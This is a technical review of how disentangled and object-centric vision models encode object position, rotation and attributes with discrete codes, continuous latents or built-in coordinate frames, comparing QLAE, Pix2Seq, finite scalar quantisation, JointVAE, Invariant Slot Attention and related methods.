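With 2-pixel bins, objects at 62.1 and 63.9 pixels have the same code, while objects at 63.9 and 64.1 have different codes even though they are closer together. This happens at every bin boundary, however many codes there are.

Finer bins make such flips more frequent but less serious. A movement of 0.1 pixels has a 5% chance of crossing a boundary between 2-pixel bins and a 0.6% chance with 16-pixel bins. If an object in a video drifts by a quarter of a pixel per frame, its coded position would stay fixed for 8 frames and then jump 2 pixels with 2-pixel bins, or stay fixed for 64 frames and then jump 16 pixels with 16-pixel bins.

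Flips are harder to interpret when the codes have no order. Comparing the indices of two frames shows that one code has replaced another, but not whether the object moved slightly or across the whole picture. An object near a boundary may also switch back and forth between two codes because of slight changes in lighting or in the encoder's output.

If a model describes one axis with a coarse code and a fine code, a small move can also change both codes. Suppose it records 40 positions with a tens digit and a units digit. A step from 19 to 20 changes both digits, and someone who changes only the units digit from 9 to 0 will move the object back to 10. The model could change only one digit per step by counting upwards in one group of ten and downwards in the next, but a person would then need the tens digit to know which way a change in the units digit moves the object.

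### Position and angle in the robot-arm data

MPI3D, the set of pictures of a real robot arm, is a good test because each of the arm's two axes has 40 settings. The other five factors have two to four values each in the version Hsu and colleagues used. The two arm axes account for about 10.6 of the 18.8 bits needed to identify a picture in the set.

Each latent number in QLAE can take only ten values, so QLAE has to spread each arm axis over several latent numbers. We can test how well this works by comparing how accurately other models predict the factors from QLAE's latent code and from a plain autoencoder's. The table gives the scores for a linear model (explicitness) and a random forest (DCI informativeness), averaged over all the factors in each dataset.

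| Dataset | Most values for one factor | Linear: plain autoencoder | Linear: QLAE | Forest: plain autoencoder | Forest: QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcor3D | 6 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Isaac3D | 8 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3D | 15 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| MPI3D | 40 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On the first three datasets, QLAE made the factors easier to predict, especially for the random forest. On MPI3D, this advantage almost disappeared, and the linear model did worse with QLAE than with the plain autoencoder. This would be expected if coarse codes work poorly for factors with many values. But MPI3D is the only one of the four datasets made from real camera images, so the number of values may not be the only cause.

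The arm's position also leaked into other parts of the code. Eight of QLAE's fourteen latent numbers shared a little information with the arm axes, and changing them moved the arm occasionally or slightly. Such leaks would be a nuisance to someone who wanted to edit only the object's colour, even if they barely affected the scores.

Baykal and colleagues also use orientation to argue against equal-sized codebooks, since it may need more values than shape does. In their traversals on Shapes3D, changing one of QLAE's latent numbers altered both orientation and shape. However, their QLAE had 16 values per codebook, enough for the 15 camera orientations in Shapes3D, so codebook size cannot fully explain why one latent number controlled both properties.

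Their results on MPI3D are also less clear than the argument. In FactorQVAE, all the latent numbers share 64 values, enough for the 40 settings of an arm axis. Its explicitness was 0.94, compared with 0.40 for QLAE and 0.35 for β-VAE. It still scored 0.77 without the penalty for dependence among the latent numbers, so much of the gain over QLAE did not require that penalty. This fits the idea that more values help, but FactorQVAE scored lower than QLAE on DCI informativeness, at 0.67 compared with 0.76. Separation was poor for both the continuous and the discrete models.

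Friede and colleagues also trained a version of their discrete model with some labelled examples and gave it the number of values each factor has. In traversals on MPI3D, this version separated object colour, object size, camera angle and background colour, but the arm angles and the object's shape remained partly entangled.

Camera angle is continuous in the world, but it takes only three values in MPI3D, and the model handled it well. Object shape also takes few values, yet the model had difficulty with it, possibly because the reconstructions were blurry. So the number of values a factor takes in the data seems to matter more than whether the factor is continuous in principle, but it is not the only source of difficulty. Two position coordinates can end up in separate discrete latents, as they did in some runs with pictures of a circle.

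### Accuracy depends on the allowed distance

A common test on CLEVR scenes is set prediction, in which a network lists every object with its properties and coordinates. *Quantized Disentangled Representations for Object-Centric Visual Tasks* (Kirilenko, Korchemnyi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best results on this task among object-centric methods. Its model builds each slot by sampling from several non-overlapping sets of discrete variables, much as SVQ builds a slot from several codebooks. Wu and colleagues nevertheless class the model among methods that use continuous latents.

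In the usual version of the test, a predicted object counts as correct if its properties match and its position is within a chosen distance of the true one. This distance strongly affects the score of a model with coarse position codes. Suppose a model always finds the right bin but has a single codebook of 64 codes for x and y together, with bins of 16 by 16 pixels. The share of objects it places within a given distance can be calculated from the area of a circle of that radius around the centre of the bin.

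| Allowed distance | Objects placed closely enough |
|---|---|
| 12 pixels | 100% |
| 8 pixels | 79% |
| 4 pixels | 20% |
| 2 pixels | 5% |

The same codes would look perfect at one distance threshold and nearly useless at another, so a high rank in set prediction is evidence of precise positions only if it holds at small thresholds.

### Coordinates as tokens

Pix2Seq, an object detector that Chen, Saxena and colleagues introduced in 2021, shows that discrete codes can record position accurately. It treats detection as a language task, in which a transformer takes an image and outputs a sequence of tokens. Each object gets five tokens, four for the edges of the box around it and one for its category. Each coordinate token stands for one of a fixed number of evenly spaced bins.

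For Pix2Seq, 500 bins were enough for images up to 640 pixels long. Each bin covers about 1.3 pixels, so rounding moves an edge by at most 0.65 pixels. Pix2Seq detected objects in COCO photographs about as well as established detectors that predict coordinates as continuous numbers.

Pix2Seq can use such fine bins because it gives each coordinate a separate token. The four coordinates share a vocabulary of 500 tokens, whereas a single token for the whole box would need a vocabulary of 500⁴, or 62.5 billion. The coordinate tokens are also readable, because the researchers decided in advance which bin each one stands for.

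However, Pix2Seq learns from photographs in which people have drawn the boxes, so it doesn't have to discover that position is a separate property, or that horizontal and vertical position are separate from each other. The training loss also treats the tokens as unordered categories, so the network needs many labelled examples to learn that bin 200 is next to bin 201. SVQ has no such labels. Pix2Seq is strong evidence that discrete codes can be precise, but it is not evidence that a model trained only to reconstruct images would find equally good codes.

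### Rounding that keeps the order

Finite scalar quantisation, which Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the codes an order. The encoder outputs a few numbers, and the model squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few evenly spaced values. Three numbers with 8, 5 and 5 possible values give 200 codes. The model has no prototype vectors to learn. *Tripod* rounds its latent numbers in a similar way.

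Rounded latent numbers keep their order, so 3 is between 2 and 4, and a flip across a rounding boundary changes the number by only one step. This makes flips much less harmful than in an unordered codebook. But the order of the numbers matches the order of positions in the picture only if the model has learned to use that number for position. If one number mixes horizontal position with colour, a single step may change both.

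*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell et al., 2025) tests this kind of code on tasks that require smooth movement. Its model learns to predict how simulated robots will move and uses the predictions to choose actions. Codes from finite scalar quantisation led to better control than unordered categories or plain integer labels. The system was competitive with leading methods, including one with a continuous latent space.

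This is a strong argument that discrete codes can support precise movement, but the way the model achieves this makes its codes hard to read. It describes each state with many small codes at once, and nothing makes each code correspond to one joint. Many coarse codes can record a position precisely when combined. For example, three codes with 2-pixel bins, each shifted by two-thirds of a pixel from the last, divide the axis into steps of two-thirds of a pixel. A network can combine them easily, but a person would have to read all three to find the position. The robots' sensors also supply joint angles and speeds directly, so the model doesn't have to extract them from images.

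The two approaches remove different costs.

| Cost | Pix2Seq's coordinate tokens | Finite scalar quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Very small with enough bins | Depends on how many values each number has |
| Order | Not built in; learned from labelled boxes | Built in for each number |
| Wrap-around and rotation | Does not arise, because the boxes have no orientation | Remains, because the two ends of the range do not meet |
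| Flips at boundaries | Remain, but move an edge by about a pixel | Remain, but change a number by only one step |

Adding more values to finite scalar quantisation would make it more precise, but might also mix the factors more, as happened in *Tripod*. Pix2Seq avoids this trade-off because its labels fix the meaning of every coordinate token, however many tokens there are.

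## Models that keep pose continuous and make other properties discrete or separate

A model can store position and pose as continuous numbers, which avoids rounding them to a short list of values, and use discrete codes for properties such as an object's type. Some models learn during training which information goes where. In others, the designers determine this by building geometry into the network or supplying labels.

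### Autoencoders with both kinds of latent

*Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (Dupont, 2018) added discrete variables to the β-VAE, whose latent variables are all continuous. The resulting model, JointVAE, samples the continuous variables as a VAE does and the discrete ones with the Gumbel-softmax, then passes all the samples to the decoder as one vector. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the model had ten continuous variables and one discrete variable with ten categories. Trained without labels, it encoded the digit's identity mostly in the discrete variable, and its slant, width and stroke thickness in continuous ones.

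The researcher chooses the number of variables and categories, but training determines what they represent. With fewer than ten categories on MNIST, similar digits such as 4 and 9 tended to share one. With more than ten, sevens with and without a middle stroke could get separate categories. On the CelebA faces, a variable with more than 100 categories started to encode the angle of the face, so a continuous factor can end up in the discrete part.

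The more typical failure is that the continuous part encodes what the discrete part should. When Dupont simply added the discrete variable to the β-VAE's loss, the model ignored it. A likely reason is that ten categories can carry at most 3.3 bits, and the networks have to learn to choose abruptly between them before they can use them, whereas a continuous number becomes useful gradually. Giving the two parts different penalty weights did not help, because the model either ignored the categories or used them for continuous factors, depending on the weights.

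Dupont's remedy was a separate information target for each part. Let K_z be the β-VAE's penalty for the continuous numbers and K_c the penalty for the discrete variable. Averaged over images, each penalty is an upper limit on how much information its part carries. The training loss is

loss = reconstruction error + γ|K_z − C_z| + γ|K_c − C_c|

where the targets C_z and C_c start at 0 and rise during training. For MNIST, γ was 30, C_z rose to 5 nats (about 7.2 bits), and C_c rose to 2.3 nats, the most that ten categories can carry. A model that ignored the discrete variable would have K_c = 0, and the last term would add 30 × 2.3 = 69 to its loss, however much the continuous numbers carried. Dupont also tried a single target for both parts, but the continuous part used all of it.

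The separate target still doesn't guarantee that the category conveys anything about the image. K_c reaches its maximum whenever the encoder assigns all the probability to one category, even if that category is the same for every image.

CascadeVAE, which Jeong and Song (2019) describe in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, closes this loophole. The model decodes each image's continuous numbers with every category in turn and compares the reconstructions, rather than having the encoder choose the category. It then assigns categories to a whole batch at once, balancing good reconstructions against a penalty for each pair of images with the same category. Training also starts with a heavy penalty on the continuous numbers and lowers it for one number at a time. On dSprites, the discrete variable is used only after 100,000 of the 300,000 training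 steps, when most of the continuous numbers are already free to record position and size.

The table shows how often the discrete variable alone identified an image's class in Jeong and Song's tests. It gives the average over training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, for the better of two settings of each model.

| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | JointVAE | CascadeVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
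| dSprites | 3 shapes | 33% | 45% (4) | 79% (16) |
| MNIST | 10 digits | 10% | 78% (7) | 84% (5) |
| FashionMNIST | 10 kinds of clothing | 10% | 52% (4) | 58% (3) |

On dSprites, where images vary in shape, position, size and orientation, JointVAE's discrete variable identified shape barely better than guessing. Dupont notes that the dataset's three shapes differ in very few pixels. On MNIST, JointVAE learned digit type first, probably because this reduced the reconstruction error most. A discrete variable may therefore encode a property because the property affects many pixels rather than because it comes in distinct kinds.

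CascadeVAE did much better on dSprites, but its results varied widely between runs. Its runs identified 79% of the shapes on average, and the best identified 99.7%. Without labels, a researcher would have to inspect each run to see which had worked.

### Continuous factors that belong to one class

JointVAE assumes that its continuous and discrete variables are independent. Choi, Hwang and Kang (2020), in *Discond-VAE*, object that some continuous factors exist only for certain classes. In a set of face photographs, for example, the size of a moustache depends on the person's sex. Their model has a discrete class variable, "public" continuous variables that have the same meaning for every class, and "private" continuous variables whose meaning can vary by class. The private variables come from a separate Gaussian for each class. Each of the three parts has its own information target, as in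 JointVAE.

Choi and colleagues tested Discond-VAE on CondSprites, a dataset they made in which squares move only horizontally and ellipses only vertically, while both vary in size and orientation. On a standard disentanglement score for the continuous latent variables, the better version of Discond-VAE averaged between 95.5 and 99.8 out of 100, depending on its size, compared with about 74 for JointVAE.

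However, the researchers calculated this score separately for true squares and true ellipses, so it does not depend on whether the model's discrete variable can tell them apart. That variable identified the shape in 60 to 72% of images across versions, compared with about 61% for JointVAE and 50% for guessing. On dSprites, where every factor applies to every shape, it did no better than JointVAE. The private numbers made position easier to separate, but the discrete variable was still unreliable at identifying shape.

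The idea may nevertheless suit orientation, because symmetry gives each shape its own range of distinguishable angles.

### Undoing the pose before choosing a category

Discrete-AIR, introduced in *Unsupervised and interpretable scene discovery with Discrete-Attend-Infer-Repeat* (Wang, Jamnik and Lio, 2018), assigns fixed roles to its continuous latent variables. Like the earlier model it builds on, it processes a scene in a loop, one object at a time.

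1. The model subtracts what it has drawn so far from the input image. A recurrent network uses the difference to decide whether another object is present and, if so, to estimate its location, size and rotation.
2. The model cuts out that part of the image and undoes the shift, scaling and rotation, so the object appears upright, centred and at a standard size.
3. An encoder assigns the object to a category. It can also output further attributes, such as a number for the style of a handwritten digit.
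4. A decoder turns the category into a template and adjusts it using the attributes.
5. The model applies the rotation, scaling and shift to the result and adds it to the drawing. It then returns to step 1, and stops when it finds no further object.

Steps 2 and 5 are inverses. Suppose the template has a corner 3 units to the right of its centre, and the object has a rotation of 90 degrees, a scale of 2 and a location of (10, 4). Step 5 rotates the corner from (3, 0) to (0, 3), scales it to (0, 6) and shifts it to (10, 10). Step 2 would take a corner at (10, 10) back to (3, 0).

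Wang and colleagues tested the model on images with up to three squares, triangles and ellipses, giving it three categories and no further attributes. After they matched each category to a shape, they found that the model had assigned the right category to about 95% of the shapes and counted the objects correctly in 98.5% of images. For images with up to two handwritten digits, they gave it ten categories and one continuous attribute, and it assigned the right category to 87% of the digits.

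These results are much better than JointVAE's on dSprites, although the datasets differ. One likely reason is that the continuous numbers in the shapes test cannot encode the shape. Moving, turning and resizing a triangle never produces an ellipse, so the model has to use the category even without an information target.

This design made reconstruction worse. The average squared error on the shapes was 0.096, compared with 0.074 for the earlier model, which describes each object's appearance with 50 continuous numbers. The main measures covered only reconstruction, counting and categories, so they did not measure how closely the location and rotation matched the true values.

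### Rotating the grid instead of the picture

A decoder can also apply a rotation by working with coordinates. Ziatdinov and Kalinin (2021), in *Robust Feature Disentanglement in Imaging Data via Joint Invariant Variational Autoencoders*, use a decoder that receives the coordinates of a pixel along with the latent code and outputs the brightness at that point. Before the coordinates x reach the decoder, the model changes them to

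R(γ)x + s

where R(γ) is a rotation by the angle γ and s is a shift. The encoder estimates both from the image. To draw a spade at another angle, the decoder draws the same spade on a rotated grid, so the rest of the latent code need not record the angle. The angle has a probability distribution defined on a circle, so it wraps around correctly.

The rest of the code consists of a category and two continuous numbers. To train the category, the model calculates the loss for every possible choice and weights the results by the encoder's probabilities, which avoids the approximation in the Gumbel-softmax. Ziatdinov and Kalinin still had to keep the continuous part from dominating, so early in training they made its penalty several times larger than the category's.

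The model was tested with four categories on pictures of clubs, spades, diamonds and hearts, and compared with a version that had no rotation or shift.

| Rotation of the pictures | Without the transformed grid | With the transformed grid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12° either way | Comparable to the full model | Separates the suits; the other two numbers control shear and size |
| Up to 60° either way | Recovers neither the suits nor the other factors | Separates the suits; the other two numbers control shear and size |
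| Up to 120° either way | Recovers neither the suits nor the other factors | Mostly separates the suits; shear and size are less cleanly separated |

The remaining difficulty at 120 degrees comes from symmetry. A club without its stem looks the same after a third of a turn, so several angles fit the picture equally well.

Building in rotation also let the model draw a suit upside down after training only on pictures turned by at most 12 degrees. A codebook of orientations would have no code for an angle that never appeared in training.

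However, the designer has to know which changes are irrelevant. Ziatdinov and Kalinin also applied the model to microscope images of a crystal film, where the position of the central atom in each cell reveals the material's electrical polarisation. They switched off the shift for these images because it might have removed the displacement they wanted to study.

### A coordinate frame for each slot

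Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Slot Attention*, bring similar geometry to slot attention. Each slot gets its own position S_p and scale S_s, and the model replaces the image coordinates of every feature with coordinates relative to that slot:

relative coordinates = (image coordinates − S_p) ÷ S_s

A slot's position S_p is the average of the feature coordinates, weighted by the slot's attention, and its scale S_s is their weighted spread. If a slot attends to three features in a row, at horizontal coordinates 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its horizontal position is 0.4 and its horizontal scale is √(0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.063. The feature at 0.5 then has the relative coordinate (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.063 ≈ 1.6. This relative coordinate stays the same if the object appears half an image further left, so the rest of the slot does not need to encode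 where the object is.

The model updates the frame after every round of attention, and the decoder uses the final frame to put the object back in place. All the values in the slot are continuous. The designers choose what the position and scale numbers mean, and the model calculates them without labels.

The scale is an object's size in the image, so it combines real size with distance from the camera, as one of SVQ's blocks does. A two-dimensional frame cannot separate the two.

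Biza and colleagues estimate an object's rotation from the direction in which its attention weights are most spread out, and limit the angle to 45 degrees. This direction is clear for a long, thin object but not for a ball or a cube. Adding rotation raised the segmentation score (ARI for object pixels) from 69.8 to 77.7 on one set of rendered furniture scenes, but lowered it from 86.5 to 80.7 on the scenes in that set with exactly four objects. It made little difference on ClevrTex and lowered the score on photographs taken from cars. The researchers suspect that symmetric objects make the estimate unreliable.

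Position and scale were more useful. On ClevrTex with a small image encoder, the score rose from 54.5 for ordinary slot attention to 66.8 with position and 78.8 with position and scale. With a stronger encoder, the gain from both shrank to less than two points (91.3 to 92.9). In a test with simple block shapes, the version with position matched ordinary slot attention with two to four times fewer training images. It also did better on objects on the right after training only with objects on the left.

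These scores measure how well the model finds objects, not whether the rest of the slot is free of position. Biza and colleagues found that the rest of the slot may still contain position, because the image encoder can detect the picture's edges from the zeros it adds around them and so pass on absolute position. The effect was limited to the borders with the small encoder but pronounced with the stronger one. When the researchers deliberately added position, scale and rotation to the rest of the slot during the attention rounds, the ClevrTex score with the small encoder rose from 79.6 to 85.4, so keeping pose separate can conflict with finding objects accurately.

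### Separating shape from texture

*Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2024) extends this design to shape and texture. Its model, DISA, divides each slot into four groups of continuous numbers, for texture, shape, position and scale. The designers choose which group represents which property before training.

Several restrictions keep shape and texture apart. The shape encoder receives only an edge-filtered image, which lacks much of the original colour and texture. The network that draws each object's outline receives only the shape numbers and the slot's frame. A second encoder produces the texture numbers from the full image, and a second decoder uses both groups of numbers to colour in the outline. A penalty also pulls the texture numbers of different objects together, and does the same for the shape numbers. This makes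 the model less likely to give red on a cube and red on a sphere slightly different values, while the reconstruction loss keeps red distinct from blue.

Majellaro and colleagues tested the separation by training classifiers on the "wrong" group, for example to predict colour from the shape numbers. On two datasets of flat shapes, these predictions were no better than guessing, while predictions from the right group were almost perfect. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, colour stayed in the texture group, but some shape information leaked into the texture numbers and some material information leaked into the shape numbers. On ClevrTex, both shape and texture leaked, and even predictions from the right group were imperfect.

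DISA has no reference frame for rotation, so it probably encodes orientation with shape. Colour and material also share one group of numbers. A person can tell which group contains an object's colour, but the colour is stored there as decimals rather than as a readable label.

### Categories with a continuous range around them

Conditional Slot Attention also makes an object's type discrete while leaving room for variation within the type. It learns a dictionary of object types, with a continuous distribution around each entry, and initialises each slot by sampling from its entry's distribution. This resembles the separate Gaussians for each class in Discond-VAE and has the same limitation. The entry identifies the type, but pose, colour and everything else that varies within the type can remain mixed in the continuous part.

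AXIOM, a 2025 system that learns to play simple video games, makes a clearer division by describing each object with a continuous position and velocity and a discrete category. This suits games because objects of the same kind usually follow the same rules wherever they are. The system can apply what it learns about one ball to every other ball, while still tracking each ball's position and velocity separately.

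### Labels on one image in a hundred

Labels can also determine what each part of a slot represents. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) divides each slot into parts for coordinates, presence, shape, colour, size and material. Every part is a continuous Gaussian, as in a VAE. Small networks turn each part into a prediction, and the model picks the most likely category for properties such as colour. The result is a list of statements such as "object 3 is red", which a symbolic program can use. The discrete step comes after the latent code, so the decoder does not have to rely on the categories.

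The model learns to reconstruct all the images, but only some have labels. With 70,000 CLEVR images, 1% labelled means 700 images. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs, and the average coordinate error.

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Coordinate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 84.1 | 82.1 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 0.09 |
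| 75% | 89.4 | 89.2 | 98.0 | 95.9 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 0.04 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | – |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that models learn structural properties such as shape and size from few labels but need more for surface properties such as colour. The number of values a property can take may matter as much. Material is also a surface property, yet the model learned it well from 1% of the labels, possibly because material has only two values, compared with eight for colour.

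The model also needed many labels to learn coordinates. Its error with all the labels was about a sixth of its error with 1% of them. Invariant Slot Attention needs no labels for position because it calculates position from the attention weights, whereas this model has to learn how its coordinate numbers correspond to positions.

The researchers then used a program to find the rule behind a set of example scenes. With labels on 1% of images, it found "contains a yellow sphere" but not "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which required more than 25%. It found "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 75% but not with 25%. This last rule depends on position, but colour accuracy rose and coordinate error fell between those two levels, so the test does not show which kind of error caused the failure at 25%.

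### Attributes as directions in a continuous slot

LinSlot represents a rival view, in which a continuous slot already contains its attributes in an orderly form. Gandhi and colleagues model a slot s as a sum of contributions from its attributes:

s = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + b

Here c₁ might describe colour and c₂ shape. Each f turns an attribute into a vector, and b is a constant. If slots have this form, changing red to blue adds the same vector to every red object's slot. In an invented example with two numbers per slot, a red cube is at (1, 4) and a blue cube is at (3, 5), so the change is (2, 1). Adding it to a red sphere at (6, 0) gives (8, 1), which should decode as a blue sphere.

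Gandhi and colleagues made such edits with several slot-based models and found that the chosen property changed as expected. The shared directions they measured on CLEVR-Easy also appeared in other models and on the other two CLEVR variants. Changes in the same property had average cosine similarities between 0.56 and 0.75, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 for changes in different properties. On MOVi-C, which has more realistic rendered scenes, the average was only 0.22 for the same property and 0.10 for different ones. The researchers attribute the lower similarity to slots that covered parts of objects or several objects.

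The directions are only roughly shared. Ordinary slot attention has a similarity of 0.66 on CLEVR-Easy, which corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees between the two vectors. An edit can still work if the decoder tolerates the difference, but a person could not read an exact value from these directions.

Measuring the directions also required matched pairs of rendered scenes, which can't be made from ordinary images because they require control over the true factors. LinSlot searches for attributes without such pairs. It represents each block as a mixture of learned prototypes, so it uses a codebook but not hard codes. Skipping the first training phase, which prepares only the slots, lowered its disentanglement score from 0.97 to 0.85.

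The additive form does not guarantee that position varies along a single direction, because each f may be curved. A move of ten pixels to the right could add one vector near the left edge and a different one near the centre. Position would then be separate from colour and shape, but to read it, a person would need to know which points on the curve correspond to which positions.

### The cost of deciding in advance

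When designers assign pose to particular numbers, a reader knows what those numbers mean without running a traversal. But the design provides no evidence that a model can discover position or rotation as a separate property, because the formula contains it from the start. It also works only for properties that the designers can describe mathematically. We know exactly how a shift or a rotation changes coordinates, but no comparably simple formula describes how an image changes when a matte object becomes shiny.

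Using a fixed set of categories also means assuming that a property is discrete and has that many values. JointVAE's ten categories suit the ten digits, but on CelebA the model sorted faces into ten identities, and Dupont doubts that identity in those pictures is discrete. With 20 categories, the same method would have produced more identities, and there would be no way to tell from training which number was right.

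Researchers also have to inspect the continuous part separately and choose which of its values to try. Dupont's traversals cover the middle 90% of each number's expected range. In DISA, enlarging an object beyond a certain point produced faulty outlines, which a shorter range might not have revealed. When researchers know the true factors, they can also compare the pose numbers with the true pose, as Tiwari and colleagues do for coordinates, and try to predict colour or shape from the pose numbers, as in Majellaro and colleagues' test of the wrong group. The prediction test matters because decimal numbers, unlike indices, have room for hidden information.

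The same checks would apply to a version of SVQ with continuous pose. A designer could give each slot a coordinate frame and leave the codebooks to colour, shape and material. With SVQ's hard codes, two slots with identical codes receive the same features and stay identical. Different frames might solve this problem by giving the same features different relative coordinates for each slot, so two matching red cubes could keep separate slots. But if the image encoder leaked absolute position, some codebooks might still encode an object's position, and a researcher would have to test for that by trying to predict position from the codes.
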